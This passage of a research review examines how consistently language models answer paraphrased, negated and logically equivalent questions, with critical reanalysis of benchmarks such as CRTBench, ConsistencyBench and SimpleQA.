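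SimpleQA does not follow this pattern. Without reasoning, the smallest model appears the most stable, but it declined to answer 90% of the questions, so it had little opportunity to change its label. Llama-3.1 8B declined 96% and had a mismatch rate of 2.6%, compared with 13.9% for GPT-4.1. Someone comparing only those two models on this benchmark could conclude that stronger models are less consistent. Long reasoning raised the mismatch rate at four of the six sizes, so it seems to help less when the task is to recall an obscure fact.

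There is a further difficulty in comparing models of different strength. A model that is almost always right has few errors that rewording could move around. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger, in *How Often Are Errors in Natural Language Reasoning Due to Paraphrastic Variability?*, offer a way to allow for this. Let $\theta$ be the share of a question's wordings that the model gets right, and $A$ the average of $\theta$ over all questions. The chance that two wordings of a question are both right or both wrong is

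$$P_C = E[\theta^2] + E[(1-\theta)^2]$$

A model with 80% accuracy can score anywhere from 0.68, if it gets four-fifths of the wordings right on every question, to 1, if it gets every wording right on four-fifths of the questions and none on the rest. The share of the total variance in correctness that comes from wording is then

$$\frac{E[\theta(1-\theta)]}{A(1-A)} = \frac{1-P_C}{2A(1-A)}$$

Faghih and colleagues report enough detail to apply this formula. On GSM8K, two randomly drawn wordings disagreed in correctness 8% of the time for GPT-4.1 and 23% of the time for Qwen3-0.6B. The share of variance due to wording is similar for the two models, at about 43% for GPT-4.1 and 47% for Qwen3-0.6B, so GPT-4.1 is more stable on GSM8K roughly in proportion to its smaller number of errors. On MATH-500 the shares are about 17% and 26%, so GPT-4.1 does seem more robust there, though the samples are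 small. Paraphrases that altered the problem may also inflate the GSM8K share for GPT-4.1, since it makes few other errors.

Srikanth and her co-authors developed the measure on paraphrases written by people, which avoids relying on one language model to test another. Crowdworkers produced 7,782 versions of 1,000 commonsense reasoning problems. The team checked all of them and allowed small changes in content if the logic of the problem stayed the same, so "The man saved 10% with a coupon" could replace "The man got a discount". None of the models they tested combined high accuracy with high consistency. Consistency rose sharply with pretraining but not with further training on the task.

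### Multiple-choice benchmarks and rankings

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* covers more models and questions, but all the questions are multiple choice. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases for each of about 53,000 questions from six benchmarks. The test kept the four options in their original order and took each model's most probable next token as its answer. The 34 models date from 2024 or earlier.

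On average, models gave the same answer to all six wordings of 70% to 85% of questions, depending on the benchmark, and gave all four possible answers to very few. Rewording usually lowered accuracy. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, 28 of the 34 models scored higher on the original wording than on typical random mixtures of the wordings, and only one scored lower.

The ranking of the models barely changed. The study measures this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Tau was above 0.9 on every benchmark, which means that, without ties, at most 28 of the 561 pairs of models changed order. This isn't surprising, because the models' average accuracy ranged from 24% to 87%, and a shift of a few points can't reorder models that are far apart. The top four averaged 87%, 86%, 85% and 84%, and their order could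 well depend on the wording. A benchmark with one fixed wording is therefore good enough to distinguish a strong model from a weak one, but a one-point lead is little evidence that one model is better than another.

The paraphrases in this study are less reliable than those of Faghih and colleagues, because nobody checked them by hand. The evidence given for their quality is that models gave more distinct answers as more paraphrases were added. But the number of distinct answers can't fall when wordings are added, and paraphrases that changed a question's meaning would also raise it. GPT-4o mini was also instructed to complete any sentence fragment "in a natural way". Some multiple-choice questions are unfinished sentences that the options complete, so finishing the sentence could change the task.

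The relation between accuracy and consistency depended on model size. Among models with more than about 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones were also more consistent, with a correlation of 0.79. Among smaller models the correlation was −0.51. The study suggests that weak models repeat an answer because they understand little of the question. A simpler explanation is that some of them always chose the same option, which would make them perfectly consistent whatever the question. Six of the weakest models had accuracies within a point of one another on all six benchmarks, as would happen if they all did this. The prompt may have encouraged it, since its only example of a valid reply was "1".

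A fixed option order also does not control for any preference the model has for a position. *RoParQ* addresses this by presenting each question with the options in eight random orders and counting it as perfectly correct only if the model is right in all eight.

### Paraphrases selected for causing errors

Paraphrases written without regard to their effect give an idea of how often rewording affects a model's answers. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model, Qwen2.5-3B, to find paraphrases that cause errors. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce more of the outputs that are rewarded. A paraphrase received no reward if another model, DeepSeek-V3, judged that it had changed the meaning. Otherwise, it received more reward for differing from the other paraphrases of the same question and, in a second stage of training, for causing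 a question-answering model to answer incorrectly.

The team then tested each of eight models on questions it had answered correctly in the original wording. The table gives the share of those questions that the model got wrong after one paraphrase, and the share it got wrong in at least one of five paraphrases. SimpleQuestions is a set of factual questions built from a database.

| Model | SimpleQuestions, one paraphrase | SimpleQuestions, any of five | TruthfulQA, one paraphrase | TruthfulQA, any of five |
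|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1% | 86.7% | 48.0% | 87.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.6% | 71.2% | 48.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.8% | 51.4% | 41.7% | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.1% | 50.3% | 41.9% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5 | 9.9% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 14.6% |

GPT-5 was far more robust to these paraphrases than the other models. It was released in August 2025 and is the newest model with paraphrase results in any of these studies, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. Larger size did not always help, since Qwen2.5-32B did no better than Qwen2.5-3B on TruthfulQA.

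These rates are not estimates of what ordinary users would see. The instruction to the paraphrasing model suggested double negatives, archaic language and unusual word order. The test also begins with questions the tested model got right, including some it got right by luck and could get wrong when they are reworded.

The special training mattered less than the paper's emphasis on it suggests. When Yu and colleagues gave the same instruction to DeepSeek-V3 without that training, its paraphrases made Qwen2.5-7B fail on 50.8% of the TruthfulQA questions it had answered correctly, compared with 45.5% for the trained model's paraphrases. The trained model's advantage is that it has a similar effect despite being far smaller.

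Meaning drift is a particular danger here because a paraphrase that changes the question can easily make a correct answer look wrong. Graduate students reviewed five paraphrases for each of 100 TruthfulQA questions and accepted 83% of individual paraphrases, while DeepSeek-V3 accepted 87.5% on the full set. If that 4.5-point gap reflects altered questions that DeepSeek-V3 wrongly accepted, it could explain much of GPT-5's 6.2% error rate, but not rates of 40% or more. The sample is too small to support a stronger conclusion.

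### Which rewordings matter

Most of these studies mix several kinds of rewording. Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026) separated four kinds in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*. They reworded yes-or-no questions by replacing a word with a synonym, replacing it with an antonym, adding a phrase that seeks agreement, or adding one that seeks it more strongly. Adding such a phrase might turn "Is this lake deep?" into "This lake is deep, isn't it?"

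Many models became more likely to answer "yes" when the question sought agreement, and they were particularly vulnerable to antonyms. These results concern different abilities. A phrase that seeks agreement doesn't change the facts in question, so a model that changes its answer is too sensitive to wording. Replacing "deep" with "shallow" normally reverses the question, which makes it closer to negation than to paraphrase, though it isn't an exact negation because a lake can be neither deep nor shallow.

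Takayama and colleagues also find some of these tendencies in pretrained models, and later training does not fully remove them. The tendency to answer "yes" therefore does not come only from training models to please users.

The evidence on vocabulary versus sentence structure is less clear. BERT-large often gave inconsistent predictions for pairs that differed only in syntax. Faghih and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Meier and others in which deeper changes of syntax were especially hard for models. But Yu and colleagues found that the paraphrases that made Qwen2.5-3B fail were only slightly longer and more grammatically complex on average than those that did not, with a large overlap between the two groups. Complex syntax may make errors a little more likely, but it doesn't predict which paraphrases will cause them.

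### Models tested on their own paraphrases

A model could apply a fact consistently and still give inconsistent answers if it misinterprets some paraphrases of a question. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes address this possibility with a test of what they call multisense consistency, in which the model itself produces the paraphrase or translation. Inconsistent answers are then harder to attribute to misinterpretation, because the model generated the second wording as a restatement of the first.

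Two of the studies already described contain a version of this test. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases for Faghih and colleagues and, in a separate step, confirmed that each one asked for the same information as the original. It then answered them no more consistently than comparable models did. On TruthfulQA, it answered 82.0% of questions correctly in at least one wording and 48.9% correctly in every wording. This 33-point gap is about the same as that of GPT-4o, which did not help write the questions.

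Yu and colleagues had Qwen3-8B answer up to eight of its own paraphrases of each question, after a judge removed those that changed the meaning. On SimpleQuestions, the model got 40.8% of the questions right at least once and 10.8% right every time.

These results weaken the misreading reply but don't rule it out. A model can see the original question when it writes or checks a paraphrase, but usually sees only the paraphrase when it answers. It could rewrite a sentence correctly by following familiar patterns and still misinterpret the result when given it alone. But such a model would lack a stable grasp of what the sentence means, so it would still be inconsistent, though about language rather than facts.

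### Does one correct answer reveal knowledge?

Faghih and colleagues interpret the gap between correct-on-any and ordinary accuracy as latent knowledge, meaning that the model has the fact but some wordings fail to bring it out. However, a model choosing among a few plausible answers can also score well on correct-on-any accuracy by luck, because each extra wording gives it another chance.

Greedy decoding doesn't remove this kind of luck. It gives the same answer to the same wording, apart from small numerical effects. But if several candidate answers are nearly tied, each new wording can change which one the model picks, much as a new random draw would. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues asked models the identical question ten times. As their title suggests, small models can vary their answers even without rewording.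 A fair test of latent knowledge would compare eight paraphrases with eight sampled answers to the original wording, and attribute only the difference to paraphrasing.

The paper's results allow a stricter test. If a model knows a fact but misses it because of one wording, it should answer most other wordings correctly. Of the TruthfulQA questions that GPT-4.1 missed in their original form, it got 44.8% right in at least one wording, but "correct" was its most common label on only 13.5%. The corresponding figures on SimpleQA were 20.4% and 7.2%. The lower figures are reasonable evidence of knowledge that the original wording failed to elicit. The other questions it got right at least once could reflect knowledge or luck, since an independent 7% chance on each of eight paraphrases gives at least one correct answer 44% of the time.

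An experiment by Yu and colleagues also counts against treating correct-on-any, the share of questions a model gets right in at least one wording, as a measure of knowledge. They trained Qwen3-8B further on paraphrased questions and tested it on new ones. On SimpleQuestions, its average accuracy across paraphrases rose from 21.2% to 26.4%, and the share of questions it got right in every wording rose from 6.1% to 16.9%, but correct-on-any fell from 38.3% to 35.4%. Correct-on-any probably fell because the model's answers varied less between wordings, which left fewer chances to be right by luck, and not because the model lost facts while becoming more accurate.

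Faghih and colleagues tried to recover latent knowledge by asking models to write several paraphrases of a SimpleQA question before answering it. Six of seven models gave more correct answers. But Qwen3-8B's correct answers rose only from 2.7% to 4.0%, while its incorrect answers rose from 48.3% to 76.3%, because it declined far less often. For GPT-3.5, the share of attempted answers that were correct fell from 19% to 15%. Writing paraphrases seems mainly to have made these models more likely to guess. The method worked better for GPT-4.1, whose correct answers rose slightly, from 39.4% to 41.8%, with almost no increase in incorrect answers.

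### What the scoring adds and hides

Some apparent instability comes from the scoring rule. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, Yu and colleagues required an exact match with the listed answer, so a paraphrase that leads a model to give a correct answer in a different form counts as a failure. In one of their example failures, a model replied "unknown" where it had earlier given the correct answer, "Spanish". This is a real inconsistency, but the paper calls it a hallucination, which wrongly suggests that the model made a false claim.

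Judging answers by meaning avoids exact matching but can leave questions out of the results. Faghih and colleagues discarded labels when their four judges did not agree enough. They sampled 511 TruthfulQA questions, but their results cover only 405 for GPT-4.1 and fewer than 240 for some small models with long reasoning. The missing questions may well include many with vague or partly correct answers, where the wording could matter most.

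The form of the task affects scores too. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues, in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, found that the accuracy of five models differed significantly between question types such as multiple choice and true/false. A paraphrase that also changes the expected form of the answer therefore mixes the effect of wording with the effect of answer format. Jang, Ahn and Shin, in *RCScore*, rewrote the problems of four benchmarks in different instruction styles, and this alone shifted accuracy by up to 16.7 points among ten models. The multiple-choice study of 34 models reports that rewording its instructions did not change answers, but it did not test this systematically.

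Scoring only correctness can also hide inconsistency, because two different wrong answers count as agreement. On GSM8K, Qwen3-0.6B gave different numbers for two random wordings of a problem 42% of the time, but one answer was right and the other wrong only 23% of the time. For GPT-4.1 the figures were 10% and 8%. Scoring only correctness therefore understates the gap in consistency between the two models.

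## Negated and logically equivalent questions

When researchers use a law of logic to rewrite a question, they know the correct answer in advance and can locate an error more precisely than with a free paraphrase. Such tests show that a model can handle one rewrite well and another badly. They give less support to the claim that models contradict themselves in ways that ordinary mistakes don't explain.

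### Four laws

The contrapositive of "If the shop is open, its lights are on" is "If the shop's lights are not on, it is not open". Both sentences rule out the same situation, an open shop with its lights off.

Double negation turns "The train is late" into "It is not true that the train is not late".

De Morgan's laws describe how "not" combines with "and" and "or". If a café does not serve both tea and coffee, it lacks tea or lacks coffee. If it does not serve tea or coffee, it lacks both.

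Quantifier rewriting exchanges "all" and "some" across a negation. "Not every guest ate" becomes "At least one guest did not eat".

If a model answers a question about a café correctly but fails when the question is rewritten using De Morgan's law, the fault probably lies in how it combines "not" with "and". If the rewrite also replaced the verb and adopted a casual tone, any of the three changes could have caused the error.

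A negated or logically equivalent version of a sentence is often longer and less common than the original, and it may require an extra step of reasoning. These differences make the comparison less precise, so a good test needs a control, such as a light rewording that keeps the logical structure.

### CRTBench

Gu and Chen built CRTBench, a set of 350 question families with 50 in each of seven categories: propositional logic, syllogisms, De Morgan's laws, quantifiers, multi-step inference, nested negation and conditional fallacies. A conditional fallacy is an invalid argument such as "Dogs are mammals, and this animal is a mammal, so it is a dog".

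The test has 1,750 questions, grouped into families of one base question and four reformulations. Every family has a double negation and a version meant to negate the base question. The other two reformulations depend on the category: 290 families have a contrapositive, 300 have a light rewording labelled "passive voice", 60 have a quantifier rewrite and 50 have a rewrite using De Morgan's laws.

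In April 2026 Gu and Chen gave the questions to five models, which had to answer "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined". They ran two of the models again at high reasoning effort, which lets a model write out more reasoning before it answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to each version.

| Model | Base | Contrapositive | Double negation | Negated | Passive | Quantifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
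| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 72.4 | 84.6 | 94.6 | 98.7 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high effort | 96.0 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 94.0 | 98.0 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 98.6 | 98.7 | 91.7 |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 92.9 | 93.4 | 95.4 | 92.3 | 99.0 | 78.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 96.9 | 94.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 98.6 | 94.3 | 83.1 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.1 | 99.7 | 90.0 |

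On De Morgan's laws, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 96% and every other model scored 100%.

Gu and Chen conclude that logical rewrites, not surface rewording, cause the inconsistency. Results for GPT-5.4-mini fit this conclusion well, with a 26-point gap between passive voice and contraposition, but results for the other companies' models do not. Claude Sonnet 4 did about equally well on passives, contrapositives and double negations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly worse on passives. Rewrites using De Morgan's laws also involve negation, but they caused almost no errors.

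### How much of the gap independent errors explain

GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of base questions correctly but got every question right in only 60.3% of families. Gu and Chen describe the model as getting individual questions right while still contradicting itself in about two-fifths of families. The percentages imply 167 wrong answers among the 1,750 questions, including 80 on contrapositives and 54 on double negations. All the errors fell in 139 families, so at least 111 of those families contained exactly one wrong answer, which makes the result look less strange.

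The baseline for independent errors is the product of the success rates on the five versions. For GPT-5.4-mini and a family with a contrapositive and a passive, that is

$$0.989 \times 0.724 \times 0.846 \times 0.946 \times 0.987 \approx 0.57$$

Families in other categories contain different reformulations. Averaging over the actual mix gives these expected scores:

| Model | Family consistency | Expected if errors were independent |
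|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.3% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high effort | 85.4% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.6% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 86.6% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.9% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% | 82% |
| o4-mini | 96.9% | 93% |

No model did worse than it would have if its errors were independent. Most did better because their errors clustered in the same families of questions, partly because some categories are hard.

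GPT-5.4-mini's family consistency is 38.6 points lower than its 98.9% accuracy on the base questions. If it had been 98.9% accurate on all five versions and its errors were independent, it would have answered every version correctly in about 95% of families. The need to get five answers right instead of one therefore explains about 4 points of the gap. Lower accuracy on the reformulations explains the rest. The model is poor at contrapositives and double negations, and its family consistency score adds no evidence of a separate defect in consistency.

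This calculation treats each rate as accuracy on the reformulation alone. A caption in the paper describes the rates as the share of families in which the model got both the base question and the reformulation right. That can't be correct, because such a share can't exceed accuracy on the base questions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash has 98.6% for negated questions and 96.9% for base questions on the same 350 families.

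Sampling error also limits the comparison between models. With 350 families, a score of 86.6% has a margin of error of about 3.6 points, so the five middle results, from 85.4% to 89.4%, are too close to rank. Only the results for o4-mini and GPT-5.4-mini without extra reasoning are clearly different from the rest.

### Labels that don't fit the questions

Some of the printed examples are true contrapositives. One family turns "If it is raining, then the ground is wet" into "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining", adds that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. Even here, the rewording changes the task. With the original rule, a model can infer wet ground directly from rain. With the rewritten rule, it has to infer that the ground can't be dry, because dry ground would mean no rain. A model could correctly classify the two rules as equivalent and still get that inference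 wrong.

The base question in the nested-negation example, "Is it true that cats are mammals?", contains no conditional, so it has no contrapositive. The version labeled contrapositive, "If someone claimed cats are not mammals, would that claim be incorrect?", is a double negation. If all 50 nested-negation families follow this pattern, about a sixth of the contrapositive items are mislabeled. The published totals don't show how many of GPT-5.4-mini's 80 errors are on those items.

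The conditional fallacy example has a different fault. Its base question is whether an animal must be a dog if it is a mammal, and the correct answer is "no". The supposedly negated version, "Can we rule out that this animal is a dog?", also has the answer "no", but a real negation would have the answer "yes". A negated question is supposed to stop a program from passing by always replying "no", but such a program would pass here because all five correct answers in this family are "no".

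"Passive voice" is also a loose label, covering both "Is the ground made wet?" and a question about whether the statement that cats are mammals is accurate. These items serve as a control for light rewording in general.

Gu and Chen generated the questions from templates and warn against broad claims about natural language. They still write that models have substantially more trouble with stacked negation than people do, although they tested no people. One version applies three negations to the claim that cats are mammals, and many readers would find it confusing too. GPT-5.4 got every version right in only half of the nested-negation families, but without human scores on the same questions, nobody can tell whether that is unusually low.

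### More reasoning helps and hurts

High reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4-mini's family consistency from 60.3% to 85.4%. GPT-5.4's overall consistency stayed at 86.6%, with 47 failed families in each run, but the failures fell into different categories.

| Category | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | 86% | 100% |
| Syllogisms | 94% | 94% |
| De Morgan's laws | 100% | 100% |
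| Quantifiers | 92% | 20% |
| Several-step inference | 100% | 100% |
| Nested negation | 50% | 94% |
| Conditional fallacies | 84% | 98% |

Outside the quantifier category, reasoning raised family consistency from 85.7% to 97.7%. On the 250 quantifier questions, GPT-5.4 answered "cannot be determined" 5 times without reasoning and 119 times with reasoning. All of these answers are wrong under the answer key, so accuracy on individual questions fell from 98.0% to 52.4%.

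Gu and Chen interpret this as excessive caution about valid inferences involving "all" and "some". Some of the caution may be justified. In modern logic, "All the guests ate" is true when there were no guests, so it doesn't imply that some guest ate. If the questions include steps from "all" to "some", then "cannot be determined" is the textbook answer unless the question says that the group has members. Gu and Chen plan to release the questions, which would let readers check whether they include such steps.

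That explanation can't account for all the results. At high effort, GPT-5.4 gave this answer to 24 of the 50 base questions and to 38 of their double negations. A question and its double negation are equivalent, so the model was inconsistent in at least 14 families, whichever answer is right.

Asking the models to think step by step had almost no effect. GPT-5.4-mini's family consistency rose by 1.4 points, which is within sampling error, and GPT-5.4's did not change. Gu and Chen take this as a sign that the gap comes from the models' abilities, not the prompt. But the standard prompt already let a model write some working before its final answer, so the two prompts may have produced similar responses. The 25-point gain from higher reasoning effort shows that GPT-5.4-mini could solve many of the problems it had missed.

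### Answering "unknown" too often

Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering*, found a similar excess of caution in GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used 204 problems from FOLIO, a collection of short stories with matching logical formulas. The models received only the formulas, which make the scope of "not" unambiguous, and labeled each hypothesis "true", "false" or "unknown". Negating a hypothesis should swap "true" and "false" and leave "unknown" unchanged.

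The premises settled the answer in 135 of the problems. GPT-5.2 answered "unknown" to 41.5% of these, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 72.6%, even though the prompt reserved that label for cases where the premises left both possibilities open. The prompt also allowed no written reasoning, so these results probably understate what the models can do.

Consistency under negation is a poor measure of reasoning when a model can answer "unknown". A program that always gave that answer would satisfy the negation rule perfectly and be right on about a third of the problems, compared with 42.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

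Huang and colleagues turned the rule into a repair method. The method asks the model about both the hypothesis and its negation, and keeps compatible answers unless both are "unknown". If an answer is "unknown", the model has to reconsider. If either the hypothesis or its negation then has a definite answer, the method infers the other. If both are still "unknown", it asks one yes-or-no question about whether the premises prove the hypothesis and another about whether they prove its negation. If the two definite answers clash, the model has to choose between them.

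Accuracy rose from 63.7% to 68.1% for GPT-5.2 and from 42.2% to 49.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The method also led Claude to wrongly give definite answers to 21 of the 69 undetermined problems, up from 13. It averaged between four and five model calls per problem. Huang and colleagues did not compare it with the same number of repeated calls on the original question, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

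### Larger sets of related questions

*Logical Consistency Under Pressure*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, presents ConsistencyBench, a test that covers more relations between questions. For example, a model might accept a conditional but deny its contrapositive, or accept each step in a chain of reasoning but reject the conclusion. The test has 1,904 questions in 493 sets, covering six categories of formal and everyday reasoning.

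GPT-4.1 did best of the 18 models, answering 83.0% of individual questions correctly, but it was consistent on only 46.7% of sets. Across all the models, the gap between accuracy and consistency ranged from 36 to 57 points. A set has about 3.9 questions on average, so if a set passes only when every answer in it is correct, independent errors would give GPT-4.1 a consistency score of roughly $0.83^{3.9} \approx 0.49$, which is close to its actual score.

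ConsistencyBench includes a repair method that needs no further training. It uses natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement implies or contradicts another, to find contradictions among a model's answers and then repairs them. Across 17 models, the method raised consistency on sets of questions by an average of 6.6 points and accuracy on individual questions by 2.8 points. GPT-4o gained the most, with 19.7 points on sets. The average accuracy gain alone could explain the average consistency gain. If a model starts between 75% and 83% accurate and makes independent errors, a 2.8-point increase in accuracy would raise its score on sets by about 5 to 7 points.

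Another workshop paper, *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, shows that consistency can also rise without such a gain in accuracy. Its method extracts the claims a model has committed to, uses a logic solver to check whether they can all be true together, and revises them if they can't. On 390 groups of related questions, consistency rose from 0.56 to 0.94, while accuracy on individual questions stayed about the same.

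A model can also contradict itself because its instructions change between questions. In *Configuration Perturbation Induces Logical Contradictions Across Related Queries*, Subramaniam gave four models 120 pairs of related questions under six configurations. These varied the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model) and whether the model had to reason step by step. Contradictions were about twice as common when the two questions in a pair were asked under different configurations as when they were asked under the same one.

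In Subramaniam's comparison, step-by-step reasoning reduced contradictions on deductive pairs but increased them on abductive pairs, which involve choosing the best explanation for some evidence. Abductive pairs were also the most fragile overall. The increase may occur because two explanations can both be reasonable, so a model that reasons longer has more chances to settle on a different one, but the comparison didn't test this.

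### Questions with "not" in them

Early left-to-right models handled negation poorly, much as BERT did, according to the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023), and instruction-tuned models still do in some settings. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, from October 2026, contains the most recent test. Its questions come from six benchmarks of facts, reasoning and images, and each has four negated versions that use "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". The score covers only questions a model answered correctly in their original form, so wrong answers to the negated versions can't be due just to missing knowledge.

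GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in 48.0% of cases when a question was negated, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 60.3%. Otherwise, they repeated the original answer, for example replying "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. Gemma 3 27B, a much smaller open model, changed its answer most often, in 62.6% of cases. When models changed their answers, the new answer was of the right type, such as another city in place of Madrid, in 87% to 98% of cases.

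When a question was negated, models repeated their original answer more often if they had been more confident in it. One would expect the opposite if knowing the answer helped a model exclude it. The wording of the questions may be partly responsible. People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a reader may assume the "not" is a mistake and answer "Madrid". A model trained to be helpful could do the same, especially when the intended answer is obvious. Human answers to these questions would show how natural that reading is.

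### Which are correct, and which are incorrect?

Ahn and Yin (2025), in *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, gave a model a question with several candidate answers and asked it to list the correct ones. Separately, they asked it to list the incorrect ones. Each option should appear in exactly one of the two lists.

In one example, the model must find the largest whole number $n$ for which $101n^2$ is at most 10,000. The options run from 7 to 11, and the answer is 9. GPT-4 picked 9 as correct, but when asked for the incorrect options, it listed 9, 10 and 11.

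To score a pair of lists, Ahn and Yin take every option that the model did not call incorrect as one it accepts. They compare this set with the options it called correct, using the F1 score, which is 1 when two sets match and 0 when they share nothing:

$$\text{inconsistency} = 1 - F_1(A_{\text{direct}},\ A \setminus A_{\text{reverse}})$$

Here $A$ is the set of all options, and $A_{\text{direct}}$ and $A_{\text{reverse}}$ are the options the model lists as correct and incorrect. In the example, GPT-4's second list implies that 7 and 8 are correct. Neither matches its first answer, 9, so the inconsistency is 1.

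Inconsistency averaged 40% for GPT-4, 60% for Qwen2.5-72B and 80% for Llama-3-8B across three sets of mathematical problems. Rewording the two requests usually shifted the scores by only a few points. The scores had a standard deviation of less than one point over five repeated runs, so random variation can't explain the result.

The formula heavily penalizes incomplete lists. A model might correctly pick one option out of five and then, when asked for the incorrect ones, name only one of the four. Nothing in either answer is false, but the formula counts every option left off the list as accepted, which gives an inconsistency of 60%, the same as Qwen2.5's average. Empty replies count as complete inconsistency, and Ahn and Yin note that the open models often failed to produce a valid answer. Inconsistency also tended to rise with the number of options, as it would if models left more of them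 out.

Ahn and Yin attribute much of the problem to negation. They found a correlation of 0.67 between their scores and error rates on a reading test about negation, but with only six models, a correlation that large could easily arise by chance. They also reduced GPT-4's inconsistency by adding a sentence explaining that the incorrect options are those that differ from the correct ones. That sentence clarifies both what "incorrect" means and that the list should be complete, so either clarification could explain the improvement.

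### "Should" and "should not"

Ethical questions have no answer key, so researchers can only check whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. Elkins and Chun (2026) tested 16 models on 14 dilemmas in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (first titled *When Prohibitions Become Permissions*). In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford surgery for his daughter and has the chance to rob a store. The models had to say whether they agreed that he should rob it and, separately, whether they agreed that he should not.

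Elkins and Chun asked four small open models whether proposed actions "should" or "should not" be taken. The models agreed with "should" 24% of the time and disagreed with "should not" 77% of the time. Elkins and Chun counted both responses as endorsement of the action.

| Models | Agreed with "should" | Agreed with "should not" |
|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | 24% | 23% |
| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 66% |
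| Four Chinese commercial models | 37% | 79% |

The small models rejected about three-quarters of proposals, whether the proposals were for or against an action. They failed to respond to "not", but this isn't evidence that they favoured the actions. The commercial models mostly reversed their answers when the proposal was negated, except on some dilemmas. In the robbery case, the US models disagreed 98% of the time with the proposal that the man should not rob the store.

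The response format may explain such results. The prompt never defined what the model was agreeing with, so a model could reply "disagree" to express disapproval of the robbery. The model also had to choose before it wrote its reasons. Two people read 198 of the responses and compared the choice with the reasoning. Of 102 responses that the measure counted as endorsements, 39 did not endorse the action, and 25 of those opposed it outright. When the human labels are adjusted for how Elkins and Chun chose the sample, endorsement across all models falls from 34% under "should" to 26% under "should not", so the rise in endorsement comes largely from the scoring.

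"Should" and "should not" are also contraries, so both can be false. Someone who thinks an action is allowed but not required can consistently reject both. Elkins and Chun acknowledge this, but the readers found only one response that took this view.

Reasoning seems to help here too. Elkins and Chun measured how much each model's endorsement rate varied across four framings of a proposal. For Grok 4.1, the largest difference between framings averaged 0.47 without reasoning and 0.20 with it. Two of the framings add a goal and a condition to the proposal, so the improvement reflects more than how the model handles negation.

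### Misreading "not" and failing to keep answers compatible

A model can give incompatible answers because it misreads "not", because it lacks the relevant fact, or because nothing makes its separate answers consistent. Kim, Koo and Lim, in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, criticize earlier work for testing negated questions separately from their positive versions, so that bad logic can't be told from missing knowledge. The October 2026 study avoids this by starting from facts the model got right. The "correct" and "incorrect" lists leave the cause unclear, since a model that can't solve the problem may guess differently each time.

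Models also give incompatible answers where misreading "not" is an unlikely cause. *Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models* describes a benchmark of 3,200 cases that tests whether models affirm premises in separate conversations but deny what follows from them. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, report that models often write proofs with faulty steps that they reject when they see the same steps in isolation. These models can recognize the errors but fail to apply that judgment when writing proofs, so they don't simply lack the logical rule.

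Huang and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They used formulas and defined negation explicitly, which left little room to misread "not", but both models still answered "unknown" to many questions that could be answered from the premises.

### Where the tests agree and where they rank models differently

Combining several logical operations is harder than applying one. GPT-5.4 had no trouble with De Morgan's laws but failed half of the nested-negation families. Bao and Fu (2026), in *Less Is More for Multi-Step Logical Reasoning of LLM Generalisation*, found a similar contrast in Qwen2-1.5B, a small model they had trained on chains of rules. The model scored at least 95% after any single rewrite but 64.5% after two to five combined rewrites.

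Bao and Fu's results on single rewrites are less reassuring than they look, because a model that makes little use of the rules will also pass a test that changes only the form of the rules. BERT and TinyLlama, which had the same training, scored between 99% and 100% on every rewrite, including the combined ones. But when Bao and Fu removed a rule that the conclusions depended on, all three models fell to between 25% and 30%, apparently because they kept answering as if the rule were still there. Most of the rewritten problems were also versions of problems the models had trained on.

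Results for contraposition vary more between tests. Nearly half of GPT-5.4-mini's errors on CRTBench involved contraposition, but the same model at high effort and every other model tested there got at least 92% of contrapositives right. Difficulty with contraposition seems to be specific to particular models and settings.

Model rankings change with the task. The reasoning model o4-mini came first on CRTBench, but it usually placed in the bottom half of the 24 models that Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested. On one of their proof-writing tasks it scored 6%, while o3, a related reasoning model, scored 22%. On ConsistencyBench, GPT-4.1, which does no extended reasoning, finished ahead of o3 and the newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Short questions with three possible answers, long proofs and sets of related questions evidently require different abilities, so a high rank on one test is weak evidence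 of a high rank on the others.

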